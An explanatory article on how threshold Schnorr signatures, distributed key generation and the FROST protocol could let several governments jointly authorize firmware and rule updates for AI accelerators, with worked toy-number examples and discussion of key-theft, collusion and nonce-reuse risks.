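# Threshold signatures and distributed key generation for jointly authorizing AI chip updates

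## What does an AI chip check before it accepts an update?

A threshold signature is a digital signature that any k of n key holders can make together, but no smaller group can. Each holder keeps only a share of the private key, and if the holders create their shares through a protocol called distributed key generation, nobody ever has the whole key. The finished signature looks like one made by a single signer, so a device needs only one public key to check it. Cryptographers have studied these schemes since the late 1980s, and firms that store cryptocurrency for clients now use them to protect large balances.

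A newer possible use of threshold signatures is to authorize updates to AI accelerators, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. An accelerator with the right protections runs only low-level code that its maker has signed, so whoever controls the signing key controls what the chip does. Several researchers have proposed using this control in agreements between states. The chips would enforce rules about AI development, and nobody could change the rules without the consent of several governments. Whether threshold signatures are a good way to express that consent depends first on what a chip does when an update arrives.

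### From build to boot

Firmware is the code that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. An owner can easily modify or replace ordinary software, but a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

Suppose version 11 of an accelerator's firmware has a security fault, and the manufacturer builds version 12 to fix it. The build produces a binary file that contains a version number. A hash function then reduces the file to a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file completely changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

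The manufacturer then signs the file, which requires a pair of keys. The private key is a large secret number, and the public key is a value the manufacturer computes from it that anyone may see. The manufacturer uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to exactly this file, but cannot use that key to sign another. Manufacturers usually keep the private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. The file and signature can travel to the data centre by any route, because any alteration on the way would make the check fail.

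When the chip next powers on, it first runs boot code from read-only memory, which the factory fixed in the silicon and no update can alter. The boot code needs a public key that an attacker cannot swap, called the root key. Some chips store the root key in the read-only memory itself. Others store only its hash, in fuses that the factory burns and nobody can restore. On those chips, the firmware package includes the full key, and the boot code hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The boot code then hashes the firmware and uses the root key to check the signature. If any check fails, the chip does not start the firmware.

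A signature check alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling version 11 to get the old fault back, because version 11 also has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. The chip refuses any firmware whose version number does not exceed the counter's value. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that this works only if someone raises the counter. If the counter stays at 10, the chip will always run version 11, fault included. He therefore wants owners to prove the new counter value through attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own key.

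These mechanisms already exist on chips in use. Nvidia's product brief for the widely used H100 accelerator, quoted by Petrie, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Public documentation gives little more detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the protections work.

His design also shows why joint control has to include the manufacturer's signing key. It adds a second public key, belonging to a regulator who permits chips to run, and stores it in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. But anyone who has the manufacturer's private key could sign new firmware that replaces the regulator's key or removes the check that uses it. Three governments that jointly held the regulator's key would have very little control if one company could still sign firmware alone.

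### The arithmetic of a Schnorr signature

Several signature algorithms can do this. The one Claus Schnorr published in 1989 is the easiest to divide among several signers because its arithmetic is unusually simple.

It works in a group, a set of elements with an operation, which one can think of as multiplication, that combines any two of them into a third. The designers choose an element g whose powers run through exactly q different elements before repeating, where q is a large prime number. Exponents then behave like hours on a clock with q hours, so g^(q+3) equals g^3. Because q is prime, one can also divide by any exponent except zero.

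Computing g^s from a 256-bit exponent s is fast, taking about 256 squarings and at most as many further multiplications. Recovering s from g^s is the discrete logarithm problem. In the elliptic-curve groups that most modern systems use, the best known method for an ordinary computer takes roughly the square root of q steps, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit q, which is far more than any existing machine can perform. No one has proved that a faster method cannot exist. A sufficiently large quantum computer would solve the problem quickly, which is why Petrie and Aarne would prefer a different family of signatures for long-lived chips.

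The signer picks a random private key s and publishes PK = g^s. To sign a message m, the signer

- picks a fresh secret random number r, the nonce, and computes R = g^r;
- computes c = H(R, PK, m), where H is a hash function whose output counts as a number on the clock of q hours;
- computes z = r + c·s, again on that clock.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The chip has PK and m, recomputes c, and checks whether

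g^z = R·PK^c.

A correctly generated signature passes because g^(r + c·s) equals g^r · (g^s)^c, and the chip needs no secret to check this.

This example uses small whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing each product by 23. The powers of g = 2 then take 11 values, so q = 11. If the private key is s = 7, PK is the remainder of 2^7 = 128, which is 13. If the nonce is r = 5, R is the remainder of 2^5 = 32, which is 9. If the hash is c = 3, then z = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by q = 11. The chip computes 2^4 = 16 on the left side of the equation and 9·13^3 on the right, which also leaves a remainder of 16.

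R must be fixed before c is known. Otherwise, a forger could pick any z and solve the equation for a matching R without knowing s. Including R in the hash that produces c enforces this order. The signer must also use a new nonce r for every message. If two signatures share the same r, subtracting one z from the other cancels it, and anyone who has seen both signatures can compute the private key as s = (z₁ − z₂)/(c₁ − c₂).

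The scheme is attractive for groups because of the last step of signing. The value z is the nonce plus a multiple of the key, so several people can produce it by each contributing a part of the sum.

### Rules that several states must approve

The main published proposal for joint control does not use this property. It comes from a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG chip has a "guarantee processor" beside or inside the accelerator, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor checks workloads against a set of rules and can halt those that break them. The rules are part of its firmware, so changing them means updating the firmware.

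In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a scheme in which a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would install their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. Every approver must sign each rule change. Each update carries an expiry date, three months ahead in their example, and an onboard clock measures the time. After expiry, the chip locks down unless its owner has installed a new update. This is meant to stop a state from avoiding a stricter rule by never installing it.

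Requiring unanimity protects each approver from unfavorable rules written by the others. But it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can get, and agreement takes longer with every approver added. Expiry makes these problems worse, because a failed negotiation would shut down every chip. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

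Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update, while still requiring all of them to approve new rules. Any choice of fraction has a drawback. If one signature is enough for an extension, a single approver can keep its own chips on the old rules after the others have moved on. If an extension takes a majority of three approvers, two of them can threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie also consider simply accepting the veto, on the ground that AI development with global consequences should have the consent of all major parties. Another option they consider is a restrictive baseline set of rules that chips would fall back on when an update expires, though they regard this as very hard to build in early versions.

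Aarne and Petrie discuss k-of-n voting as an alternative, with different numbers of votes for different states. They expect major powers to resist it unless they can block a decision alone. They write that a state needs at least n − k votes to do this, but it needs n − k + 1. Under a 5-of-7 rule, for example, a state with two votes can't block a decision, because the other states have the five votes needed to approve it.

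Cryptographically, all of this is a separate-key policy. The companion volume on technical options includes pseudocode for the check. The chip stores a list that pairs each authorized signer with a public key. It hashes the firmware, skips duplicate signatures and any from unlisted signers, verifies each remaining signature under its signer's key, and accepts the update once k of them have passed. An update can itself change the list or the number k, and different kinds of update can require different majorities. A threshold signature would replace the list with one public key and one check of the kind shown above. However, an arrangement with two thresholds, one for new rules and one for extensions, would need two shared keys.

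In late 2026, governments were pursuing controls other than jointly held chip keys. Eastland reported in December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chip and equipment sales to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Measures before Congress would require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers must use a tool Nvidia controls to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even a channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, according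 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). None of these four reports mentions a state that has adopted jointly held chip keys, though such coverage would not reveal a confidential arrangement.

### Updates and licences

If each update lasts three months, the approvers sign about four a year, plus any extensions, and each one serves every chip. That is few enough that officials could meet in person to sign them.

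Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial-scale AI hardware carry a trusted chip. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The purpose is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so one set a week, or 52 a year, would work for any number of chips. The three bodies therefore could not keep one country's machines running without keeping everyone's running.

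A licence, by contrast, is permission for one chip or part of a chip. In Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity, a serial number that prevents reuse, and an allowance of clock cycles (10^15 in his example). At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip, the allowance lasts just under a week.

A later design multiplies the number of licences. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" through each accelerator, so that an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Every block produces its own random challenge and keeps working only after it receives a licence for that challenge. In a footnote Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.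 (His five-year total of 36 trillion is ten times too high; the product is 3.65 trillion.)

| What the signature permits | Who or what it covers | Signing load for a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| New rules, Aarne and Petrie | All chips, about three months | About 4 a year, plus extensions |
| Continued running, *d/acc* | All chips, one week | 52 a year |
| Licence per chip, Petrie (2024) | One chip, just under a week | About 1.7 a second |
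| Licence per block, Petrie (2025) | One block, half a day | About 23,000 a second |

The last figure depends on how long a licence lasts. Petrie suggests validity periods of days to protect against network failures, and at three days the load would drop to about 3,900 licences a second. That is still too many for a procedure in which several governments exchange messages and a person in each capital looks at what the government is signing. Licences can help with updates, however. In the flexHEG design, a licence can specify a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware then stops until its owner installs the newer version.

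### Who might attack the keys

The main adversary in Petrie's off-switch paper is a covert private project with roughly a billion dollars in funding that wants to unlock large numbers of chips. The paper's more ambitious threat model is a state that openly attacks chips in its possession. Such attackers may cut circuits or disturb the voltage, and no signature scheme helps once they can bypass the check. Three other adversaries target the keys, and defending against them depends on how the key holders share authority.

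In an ordinary system, anyone who steals the single signing key can sign any firmware or licence. In both his papers, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve instead. If the number required, k, is at least two, one stolen key or share is not enough.

Some holders may also collude against the others. A group smaller than k cannot produce a signature, so a higher k protects against larger groups. But a holder may also want to prevent signatures, either to extract concessions or because a shutdown would hurt its rivals more than itself. Forging a signature takes k holders and blocking one takes n − k + 1, so raising k by one means that forging takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer. This is true whether the holders use separate keys or a shared key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two holders can neither forge a signature nor block one. Under a 5-of-5 rule, even four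 holders cannot forge a signature, but any one holder can block it.

Destroying keys has the same effect as refusing to sign, except that negotiation can't reverse it. Petrie warns that chips could stay disabled permanently if an attacker deleted every copy of the licensing key, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. In a joint scheme, the attacker has to destroy the keys of only n − k + 1 holders, including any backups, but each backup also gives a thief another copy to steal.

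## How can a group create a signing key that no member holds?

The private key of a Schnorr signature is a number modulo q. One way to divide it among three holders is to pick three random numbers that add up to it modulo q. Two holders could learn nothing about the key by combining their numbers, but all three would have to take part in every signature, and if one of them lost its number, the key would be lost too. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way of dividing a secret that tolerates such losses, and most threshold signature schemes build on it.

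### Shamir's secret sharing

Two points determine a line, so someone who knows a key can split it by choosing a random line whose height at x = 0 is the key, then giving holder 1 the height at x = 1, holder 2 the height at x = 2, and so on. Any two holders can redraw the line and read the key at x = 0. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits exactly one line through that holder's point.

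For a larger k, a polynomial with k coefficients replaces the line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍k₋₁₎x^(k−1)

Here s is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any k points determine the polynomial, but k − 1 points leave every value of s equally likely. All the arithmetic is modulo q, which means that numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach q.

The powers of 2 modulo 23, used earlier, have q = 11. If the key is 9 and the line is 9 + 3x, the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 15 and 18. Reducing these modulo 11 gives the three shares, 1, 4 and 7.

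The key is a weighted sum of any k shares, so the holders do not have to redraw the line. The weights come from a formula called Lagrange interpolation and depend only on which holders take part. The weight of holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participating holders j. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula in its specification of FROST, a protocol that lets holders sign together.

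If holders 1 and 3 take part, their weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 on an 11-hour clock means multiplying by 6, since 2·6 = 12, which is 1 on the clock. The weights are therefore 7 and 5, and 7·1 + 5·7 = 42, which is 9 on the clock. Holders 1 and 2 have weights 2 and 10 and get the same result, because 2·1 + 10·4 is also 42.

To sign, each holder multiplies its share by its weight and uses the product to compute its part of the signature, so nobody has to assemble the key.

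### The trouble with a dealer

The simplest way to create the shares is to use a trusted dealer, who picks the key, computes the shares, hands them out privately and then deletes everything. But *ChillDKG*, a draft specification for Bitcoin wallets by Ruffing and Nick, points out that a compromised dealer can forge any signature. Nobody can check that the dealer deleted the key, because copying it leaves no trace. If the matching public key is stored in the fuses of a million chips, a copy of the signing key can be used to forge signatures for as long as the chips run.

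Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) raised this objection in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, when secret sharing was about a decade old. They called every earlier scheme "autocratic" because it relied on one person or device that all the participants trusted unconditionally. Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons.

Rival states would struggle to agree on a dealer. The chip's manufacturer is subject to the laws of some government, probably one of the holders. A neutral country might have weaker defences against spies than the states whose key it creates. If a sealed machine created the key, the states would still have to trust whoever built it. Some hash-based signature schemes still need a dealer, but Schnorr signatures do not.

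*Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* explains that without a dealer, the holders no longer have to trust an authority, but they need secure channels to each other.

### Pedersen's protocol

In 1991, Torben Pedersen described a protocol in which every holder picks a random number and acts as the dealer for it. The private key is the sum of these numbers, and nobody ever computes it. The protocol's many variants share the following steps, shown here for a 2-of-3 key.

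1. **Each holder picks a random polynomial with k coefficients.** Holder 1 picks 3 + 2x, holder 2 picks 5 + 4x and holder 3 picks 1 + 8x.

2. **Each holder publishes a commitment to every coefficient.** The commitment to a coefficient a is g^a. Holder 1 publishes 2^3 = 8 and 2^2 = 4. Holder 2 publishes 9 and 16, and holder 3 publishes 2 and 3. At real sizes, nobody can work back from a commitment to the coefficient, because that would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.

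3. **Each holder privately sends every other holder one value of its polynomial.** Holder j receives the value at x = j. Each holder also computes the value meant for itself.

4. **Each holder checks what it received.** Paul Feldman showed in 1987 how to do this with the commitments. If holder i published A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and sent the value v to holder j, then g^v must equal A₀ · A₁^j · A₂^(j²) and so on. Holder 3, for example, received 6 from holder 2. It computes 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 23, and 9·16^3, which also leaves 18. If holder 2 had sent 7 instead, the left side would have been 13.

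5. **A holder whose check fails complains publicly.** The accused holder must then publish the disputed value, and everyone can test it against the commitments. If it fails the test, the others drop the accused holder's polynomial from the sum. Publishing the value normally gives an attacker nothing new, because either the accuser or the accused is lying, and both of them already knew it.

6. **Each holder adds up the values it has.** The total is its share. Multiplying the commitments to the constant terms gives the public key.

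| | Holder 1 gets | Holder 2 gets | Holder 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 (3 + 2x) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| From holder 2 (5 + 4x) | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| From holder 3 (1 + 8x) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Share (the sum) | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The three polynomials add up to 9 + 3x, the line from the earlier example, but no holder has seen it. The public key is 8·9·2 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6, as does 2^9. Anyone can also use the published commitments to compute g raised to each holder's share. The results here are 2, 16 and 13, and the group can later use them to check each holder's part of a signature.

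Distributed key generation produces an ordinary public key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires this of any distributed key generation scheme submitted to NIST, the American standards agency.

### Two advantages of publishing last

Pedersen's steps leave an opening for a holder who waits to see the others' commitments before choosing its own.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 have published 8 and 9 for their constant terms. Holder 3 wants the public key to be 16 because it knows that 16 = 2^4. The product of 8 and 9 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, so holder 3 publishes 13, because 3·13 = 39 leaves a remainder of 16. This cancels the others' contributions, and holder 3 alone knows the group's private key, 4. Holder 3 did not need to know which power of 2 equals 13. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack.

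In a 2-of-3 group, step 4 would catch it. Holder 3 has to send correct values to two honest holders, but two correct values would determine its line, including the constant it doesn't know. This defence fails when there are fewer than k honest holders. If two holders in a 3-of-4 group collude, only two honest holders remain. The colluding holders can choose the values for those two first and then compute commitments that match. Every check passes, and the colluding pair has a signing key that should require three holders to use.

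FROST is meant to be secure in such groups, so its key generation also requires a proof of possession. Each holder signs its own holder number, using its constant term as the private key. The others check the signature, using that holder's published commitment as the public key. A holder that computed a convenient commitment without knowing the constant behind it can't produce this signature. Signing the holder number prevents anyone from presenting another holder's commitment and proof as their own.

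Even with a proof of possession, a holder can still influence the public key. After seeing the others' commitments, holder 3 can pick a constant, compute the resulting public key, and try again until it gets one it likes. With about a million attempts, it can get a public key whose last 20 bits are all zero. Making everyone fix their commitments before seeing the others' only partly solves the problem. An attacker who controls two holders can compute the public key with and without one of them, then get that holder excluded if the key is better without it. If the attacker wants a key whose last bit is zero, this raises the chance from 1/2 to 3/4.

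*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007) showed that a few dishonest holders can bias Pedersen's protocol in this way, and presented a replacement that produces evenly distributed keys. The holders first commit to their polynomials in a form that reveals nothing about the public key, and open the commitments only after settling whose contributions count. This takes more communication. It also requires a majority of honest holders, because without one no protocol can guarantee that it will finish and produce an unbiased key.

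For Schnorr signatures, the bias matters little. The attacker can influence the key, but the honest holders still contribute a random part that the attacker does not know. An attacker who could compute the private key from the biased public key could subtract its own part and solve the discrete logarithm problem for the random honest part. Ruling out forgery by an attacker who has not found the key takes a longer argument. Gennaro and colleagues give one, proving that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures. Their proof is weaker than the one for unbiased keys, so a cautious designer who relied on it alone would choose a larger mathematical group.

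Other schemes need their own proofs. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* supplies one for BLS signatures, which holders can produce without exchanging messages with each other. Some signing protocols run a key generation to create the nonce for each signature, so a weakness in the key generation would recur every time the group signs. Ruffing and Nick tell users not to combine their protocol with any scheme except FROST unless someone has analysed the combination.

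### When the holders disagree about what happened

Steps 2 and 5 assume that everyone sees the same version of whatever a holder publishes. Sending a message to every other holder does not ensure this, because a dishonest sender can send different versions. Protocol papers therefore specify "reliable broadcast", which implementers often have to supply themselves. *No More Guesswork*, a set of conference slides by Nick and Ruffing, shows documentation for a FROST implementation that leaves the broadcast channel to its users. The slides also report that ChatGPT models interpreted "reliable broadcast" as guaranteed delivery and overlooked dishonest senders.

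The key generation protocol proposed in the FROST paper can fail even with a correct broadcast channel, because it leaves out the complaint procedure. A holder whose check fails just stops. Ruffing and Nick describe a 2-of-3 group in which a dishonest holder sends a correct private value to one honest holder and a wrong one to the other. The first honest holder finishes, believes that the key is ready and sends bitcoin to it, while the second has stopped and has no share. Signing takes two shares and the honest holders have only one between them, so the money is lost unless the dishonest holder helps.

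If the first honest holder had told a manufacturer to burn the public key into chips, the dishonest holder could veto every future update. A 2-of-3 rule is supposed to deny any single holder that power. The group could not fix this by creating a new key, because the old one would already be in the chips' fuses.

### Agreement and backup in ChillDKG

ChillDKG is Ruffing and Nick's attempt to specify a key generation protocol that implementers can use as is. Each holder has a long-term key pair, the host key, which identifies it to the others. The holders must first check that they have each other's real host public keys. They can do this by comparing a short hash of the full list, for example over the phone or at a meeting. No protocol can protect them from impostors without a check like this.

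In the first round, each holder sends a coordinator its commitments, its proof of possession and encrypted private values for the other holders. The sender encrypts each value by adding a secret number that only it and the recipient can compute. The coordinator adds up the encrypted values for each holder and sends that holder only the total. The recipient subtracts the secret numbers to get its share, which it checks against the combined commitments. The coordinator never sees a share. A cheating coordinator can make the session fail but cannot help forge a signature.

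In the second round, each holder signs the transcript, a record of the session's results that includes the commitments and the encrypted shares. A holder finishes only once it has valid signatures on the same transcript from all n holders, which together form a success certificate. A holder that lost its connection may still be waiting, but any holder that has finished can show it the certificate later, even years later when requesting a signature. In the 2-of-3 example, the cheated holder would have refused to sign the transcript, so nobody would have obtained a certificate or used the key.

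Ruffing and Nick also advise getting confirmation from every holder before relying on the public key. For chips, the manufacturer should have all n signed confirmations before it burns the key into any chip. Even specialists found the details hard to get right. Ruffing (2024), in *BIP Draft*, announced a new version of the specification that fixed a security flaw in which the signatures meant to prove agreement did not cover the whole message.

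The transcript also serves as a backup. It contains every holder's share in encrypted form, and a holder can recover its own share from the transcript, the certificate and its host secret key. The transcript and certificate are the same for everyone and need not be secret, so a holder that loses them can ask any other holder for a copy. Only the 32-byte host secret key needs a protected backup. But a thief who obtains that key and the transcript can also recover the share, and the backup goes out of date if the holders later replace their shares.

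ChillDKG does not finish if a holder misbehaves or goes silent, so any one holder can prevent the key from being created. Ruffing and Nick defend this choice, arguing that leaving out an unresponsive holder would turn a 3-of-5 key into a 2-of-4 key and that a dishonest coordinator could exclude any holder. A failure seems acceptable for states, since they would create the key before any chip depends on it and could try again.

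Finding out who caused the failure is harder. An honest holder that stops can name a suspect, but the accusation is reliable only if the network worked and the coordinator was honest. Two honest holders may name different suspects, and neither can prove its accusation to the others. A state that wanted to delay an agreement could sabotage the session and deny it.

### Bad random numbers and colluding holders

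All of this depends on random numbers, and an intelligence agency might sabotage the machine that produces them. One sabotaged machine is enough to reveal a key made by a dealer, but a key made by a distributed protocol stays unpredictable as long as at least one honest holder's contribution is random and secret. Suppose an attacker predicts that holders 1 and 2 will choose the constants 3 and 5. The private key is then 8 plus holder 3's constant, so it could still be any of the 11 numbers on the clock.

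This protects the key only if the shares also stay secret. In ChillDKG, a holder's host secret key determines its polynomial and decrypts its share. An attacker who can predict that key gets the share, just as if the holder had joined the attack. In a 2-of-3 group, the attacker needs two such holders to reconstruct the signing key, so holders should not all buy their equipment from the same supplier. The protocol also uses fresh random numbers in each session to encrypt outgoing values. If only these are predictable, an attacker can read what the holder sends but not what it receives, so the holder's share stays secret.

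A group can add sources of randomness without adding share holders. *schnorr_fun*, a software library with an implementation based on ChillDKG, lets a party contribute randomness to the key without receiving a share. States could use this to let an international organization help create the key without giving it a vote on updates.

No key generation protocol can protect the key from k colluding holders. Ruffing and Nick promise only that up to k − 1 dishonest holders, even with the coordinator's help, cannot forge a signature. In the toy example, holders 1 and 3 can compute 7·1 + 5·7 and obtain the private key, 9. Once they have done this, each can keep a copy and sign alone, and the signatures will not reveal who made them. Replacing everyone's shares would not undo this, because the key stays the same.

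## How do holders sign together with FROST?

Signing an update requires computing z = r + c·s, where s is the private key, r is a fresh nonce and c is a hash that depends on the message. In a threshold scheme, no holder may know s. No holder may know r either, because anyone with r and the finished signature can solve for s. The holders already have shares of s from key generation. For each signature, they must also build a nonce from secret contributions and fix it before anyone can compute c.

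FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, lets holders sign together in two rounds of messages. Connolly and colleagues, including Komlo and Goldberg, later wrote the detailed specification, RFC 9591. It is a reference for implementers, not a formal standard.

### The two rounds

A coordinator chooses at least k holders to take part and relays their messages.

1. Each holder picks two random nonces, d and e. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator its commitments, g^d and g^e.
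2. The coordinator sends every chosen holder the message and the list of all their commitments. Each holder confirms that its own number and commitments are in the list.
3. Each holder computes a binding factor, ρ, for every holder on the list. This is a hash of the group's public key, the message, the whole list and that holder's number.
4. A holder contributes d + ρ·e to the group's nonce. Nobody else can compute this number, but anyone can compute g^(d + ρ·e) by multiplying g^d by (g^e)^ρ. The product of these values for all the chosen holders is R, and each holder then computes c = H(R, PK, m).
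5. Each holder computes its response, d + ρ·e + c·λ·s, where s now stands for its own share and λ for its Lagrange weight. It deletes its nonces and sends the response to the coordinator.
6. The coordinator adds up the responses to get z, and checks the signature (R, z) against the public key, just as a chip would.

The second nonce and the binding factor tie each holder's response to one message and one list of commitments. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) explains that responses from sessions with different messages or commitments do not combine into a valid signature. One nonce per holder would be enough for the arithmetic, but without this protection, an attacker who took part in many sessions at once could assemble a signature on a message that no honest holder had approved.

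The 2-of-3 key from the earlier example shows the steps in numbers. The private key is 9, the public key is 6, and holders 1 and 3 have shares 1 and 7. When they sign together, their weights are 7 and 5. Exponents wrap around at 11, and powers of 2 wrap around at 23. The binding factors and the hash c are made up, since a real hash would not give such small numbers.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|
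| Nonces d and e | 2 and 5 | 4 and 1 |
| Commitments g^d and g^e | 4 and 9 | 16 and 2 |
| Binding factor ρ | 3 | 2 |
| Contribution to the nonce, d + ρ·e | 17, which is 6 | 6 |
| Response, with c = 4 | 6 + 4·7·1 = 34, which is 1 | 6 + 4·5·7 = 146, which is 3 |

The two contributions add up to 12, which is 1 on the clock, so R should be 2^1 = 2. The coordinator gets the same value from the commitments alone, because 4·9^3 and 16·2^2 both leave a remainder of 18, and 18·18 = 324 leaves 2. The responses add up to z = 4. A chip that receives the signature (2, 4) computes 2^4 = 16 on one side and 2·6^4 = 2,592 on the other, which also leaves a remainder of 16.

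If the final check fails, the coordinator can test each response separately. During key generation, everyone received g raised to each holder's share, which is 13 for holder 3. An honest response from holder 3 must satisfy g^response = 18·13^(4·5), and both sides come to 8. If holder 3 had sent 5 instead of 3, the left side would have been 9. Connolly and colleagues suggest running these separate tests only after a failure, since they take more computation than one check of the finished signature.

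The coordinator learns nothing secret during signing. FROST is designed to prevent forgery even when the coordinator colludes with k − 1 holders, and the messages can travel over a public channel as long as the recipients can tell who sent them. A dishonest coordinator can still block a signature, and so can any chosen holder, because every chosen holder must respond correctly. Inviting a fourth holder to a 3-of-5 signing therefore doesn't provide a spare, because the weights change and all four must respond.

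### Exchanging commitments in advance

The first round does not use the message, so holders can send the coordinator a stock of commitments months before there is anything to sign. In Komlo and Goldberg's original design, this was a separate preparatory stage. When an update arrives, the coordinator takes one unused pair of commitments from each chosen holder and starts the second round.

Each holder must then store the matching nonces. Twelve pairs would cover a year of quarterly updates, with two failed attempts allowed for each update. At 32 bytes per nonce, they take up only 768 bytes, but they need the same protection as the share. Suppose a thief copies holder 1's nonces, 2 and 5, and later sees its response, 1. The thief computes the binding factor and the hash c from public values, then subtracts the nonce contribution, 6, from the response. This leaves −5, which is 6 on the clock.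 Dividing by c·λ = 28, which is also 6 on the clock, gives the share, 1.

Using a stored pair twice is dangerous even if nobody steals it. With an ordinary Schnorr key, two signatures with the same nonce reveal the key. In FROST the binding factor changes from one session to the next, so an attacker has three unknowns to find: d, e and the share. Three responses normally provide enough equations. If holder 1 used the same nonces in three sessions, with binding factors 3, 1 and 4 and hashes 4, 2 and 1, it would send the responses 1, 10 and 7. The equations are

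d + 3e + 4·7·s = 1
d + e + 2·7·s = 10
d + 4e + 7·s = 7

and on the 11-hour clock they have one solution, d = 2, e = 5 and s = 1. Another holder of this 2-of-3 key could then combine the stolen share with its own and recover the private key. Nobody should treat two uses as safe, however. The rule in the specification is one use, after which the holder must delete the nonces.

Backups make this rule easy to break by accident. If a government restores its signing machine from last month's backup, nonces that it has used since then reappear as unused. Even a machine that keeps no stock of commitments can reuse nonces if someone copies its state between the two rounds and later restores it. Backups should leave out the nonces, and a restored machine should discard any it finds and make new ones. The machine should also delete each nonce pair before sending the response, so that a crash between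 the two steps wastes the pair instead of leaving it to be used again. Connolly and colleagues let the coordinator keep a record of used commitments as a further safeguard, but this does not help against a dishonest coordinator.

### Why the nonces have to be random

A lone signer doesn't need to store nonces or choose them at random. In the common signature scheme Ed25519, the signer hashes a secret together with the message and uses the result as the nonce. Different messages get different nonces, and signing the same message again just produces the same signature.

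Deriving nonces from the share and the message is unsafe in a group, because c depends on everyone's commitments. Suppose holder 1 derives its nonces this way. Holder 3 asks for a signature on an update, receives holder 1's response, and claims that the session failed. It then repeats the session with the same update but new commitments of its own. Holder 1 produces the same d and e, but the binding factor and c have changed. After three sessions holder 3 can solve the equations above, even though holder 1 has approved only one update and followed its instructions exactly.

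FROST holders draw 32 fresh random bytes for each nonce and hash them together with their secret key share. If a faulty generator produces bytes that an attacker can predict, the attacker still can't compute the nonce without the share. But hashing in the share doesn't prevent repeated nonces, because the same bytes and the same share give the same nonce.

A scheme that was safe without random nonces would also remove the risk from backups. Komlo and Goldberg later proposed a stateless scheme called Arctic, in which the number of slow operations each signer performs grows with the square of the threshold. With a threshold of three, each signer would perform about a dozen, so Arctic would be fast enough for a small group of states.

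### How long signing takes between offline sites

States would probably keep their shares on air-gapped machines, which have no network connection, so a person would have to carry every message in and out. To estimate the delay, suppose three of five holders sign and the manufacturer acts as coordinator. Also assume the holders already have the update file, have decided to approve it, and begin on an agreed date. Couriers leave for all sites at once, a one-way trip takes a day, computing takes no time, and nobody makes a mistake.

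| Method | Messages once the update is ready | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| FROST, both rounds | 3 commitments, 3 requests, 3 responses | 3 days |
| FROST, commitments sent in advance | 3 requests, 3 responses | 2 days |
| Separate keys | 3 ordinary signatures | 1 day |

If the coordinator first has to ask the holders to begin, the request adds three messages and a day. The holders can also work without a coordinator by sending their commitments and then their responses directly to each other. That takes 12 messages and two days, plus a day to deliver the signature to the manufacturer.

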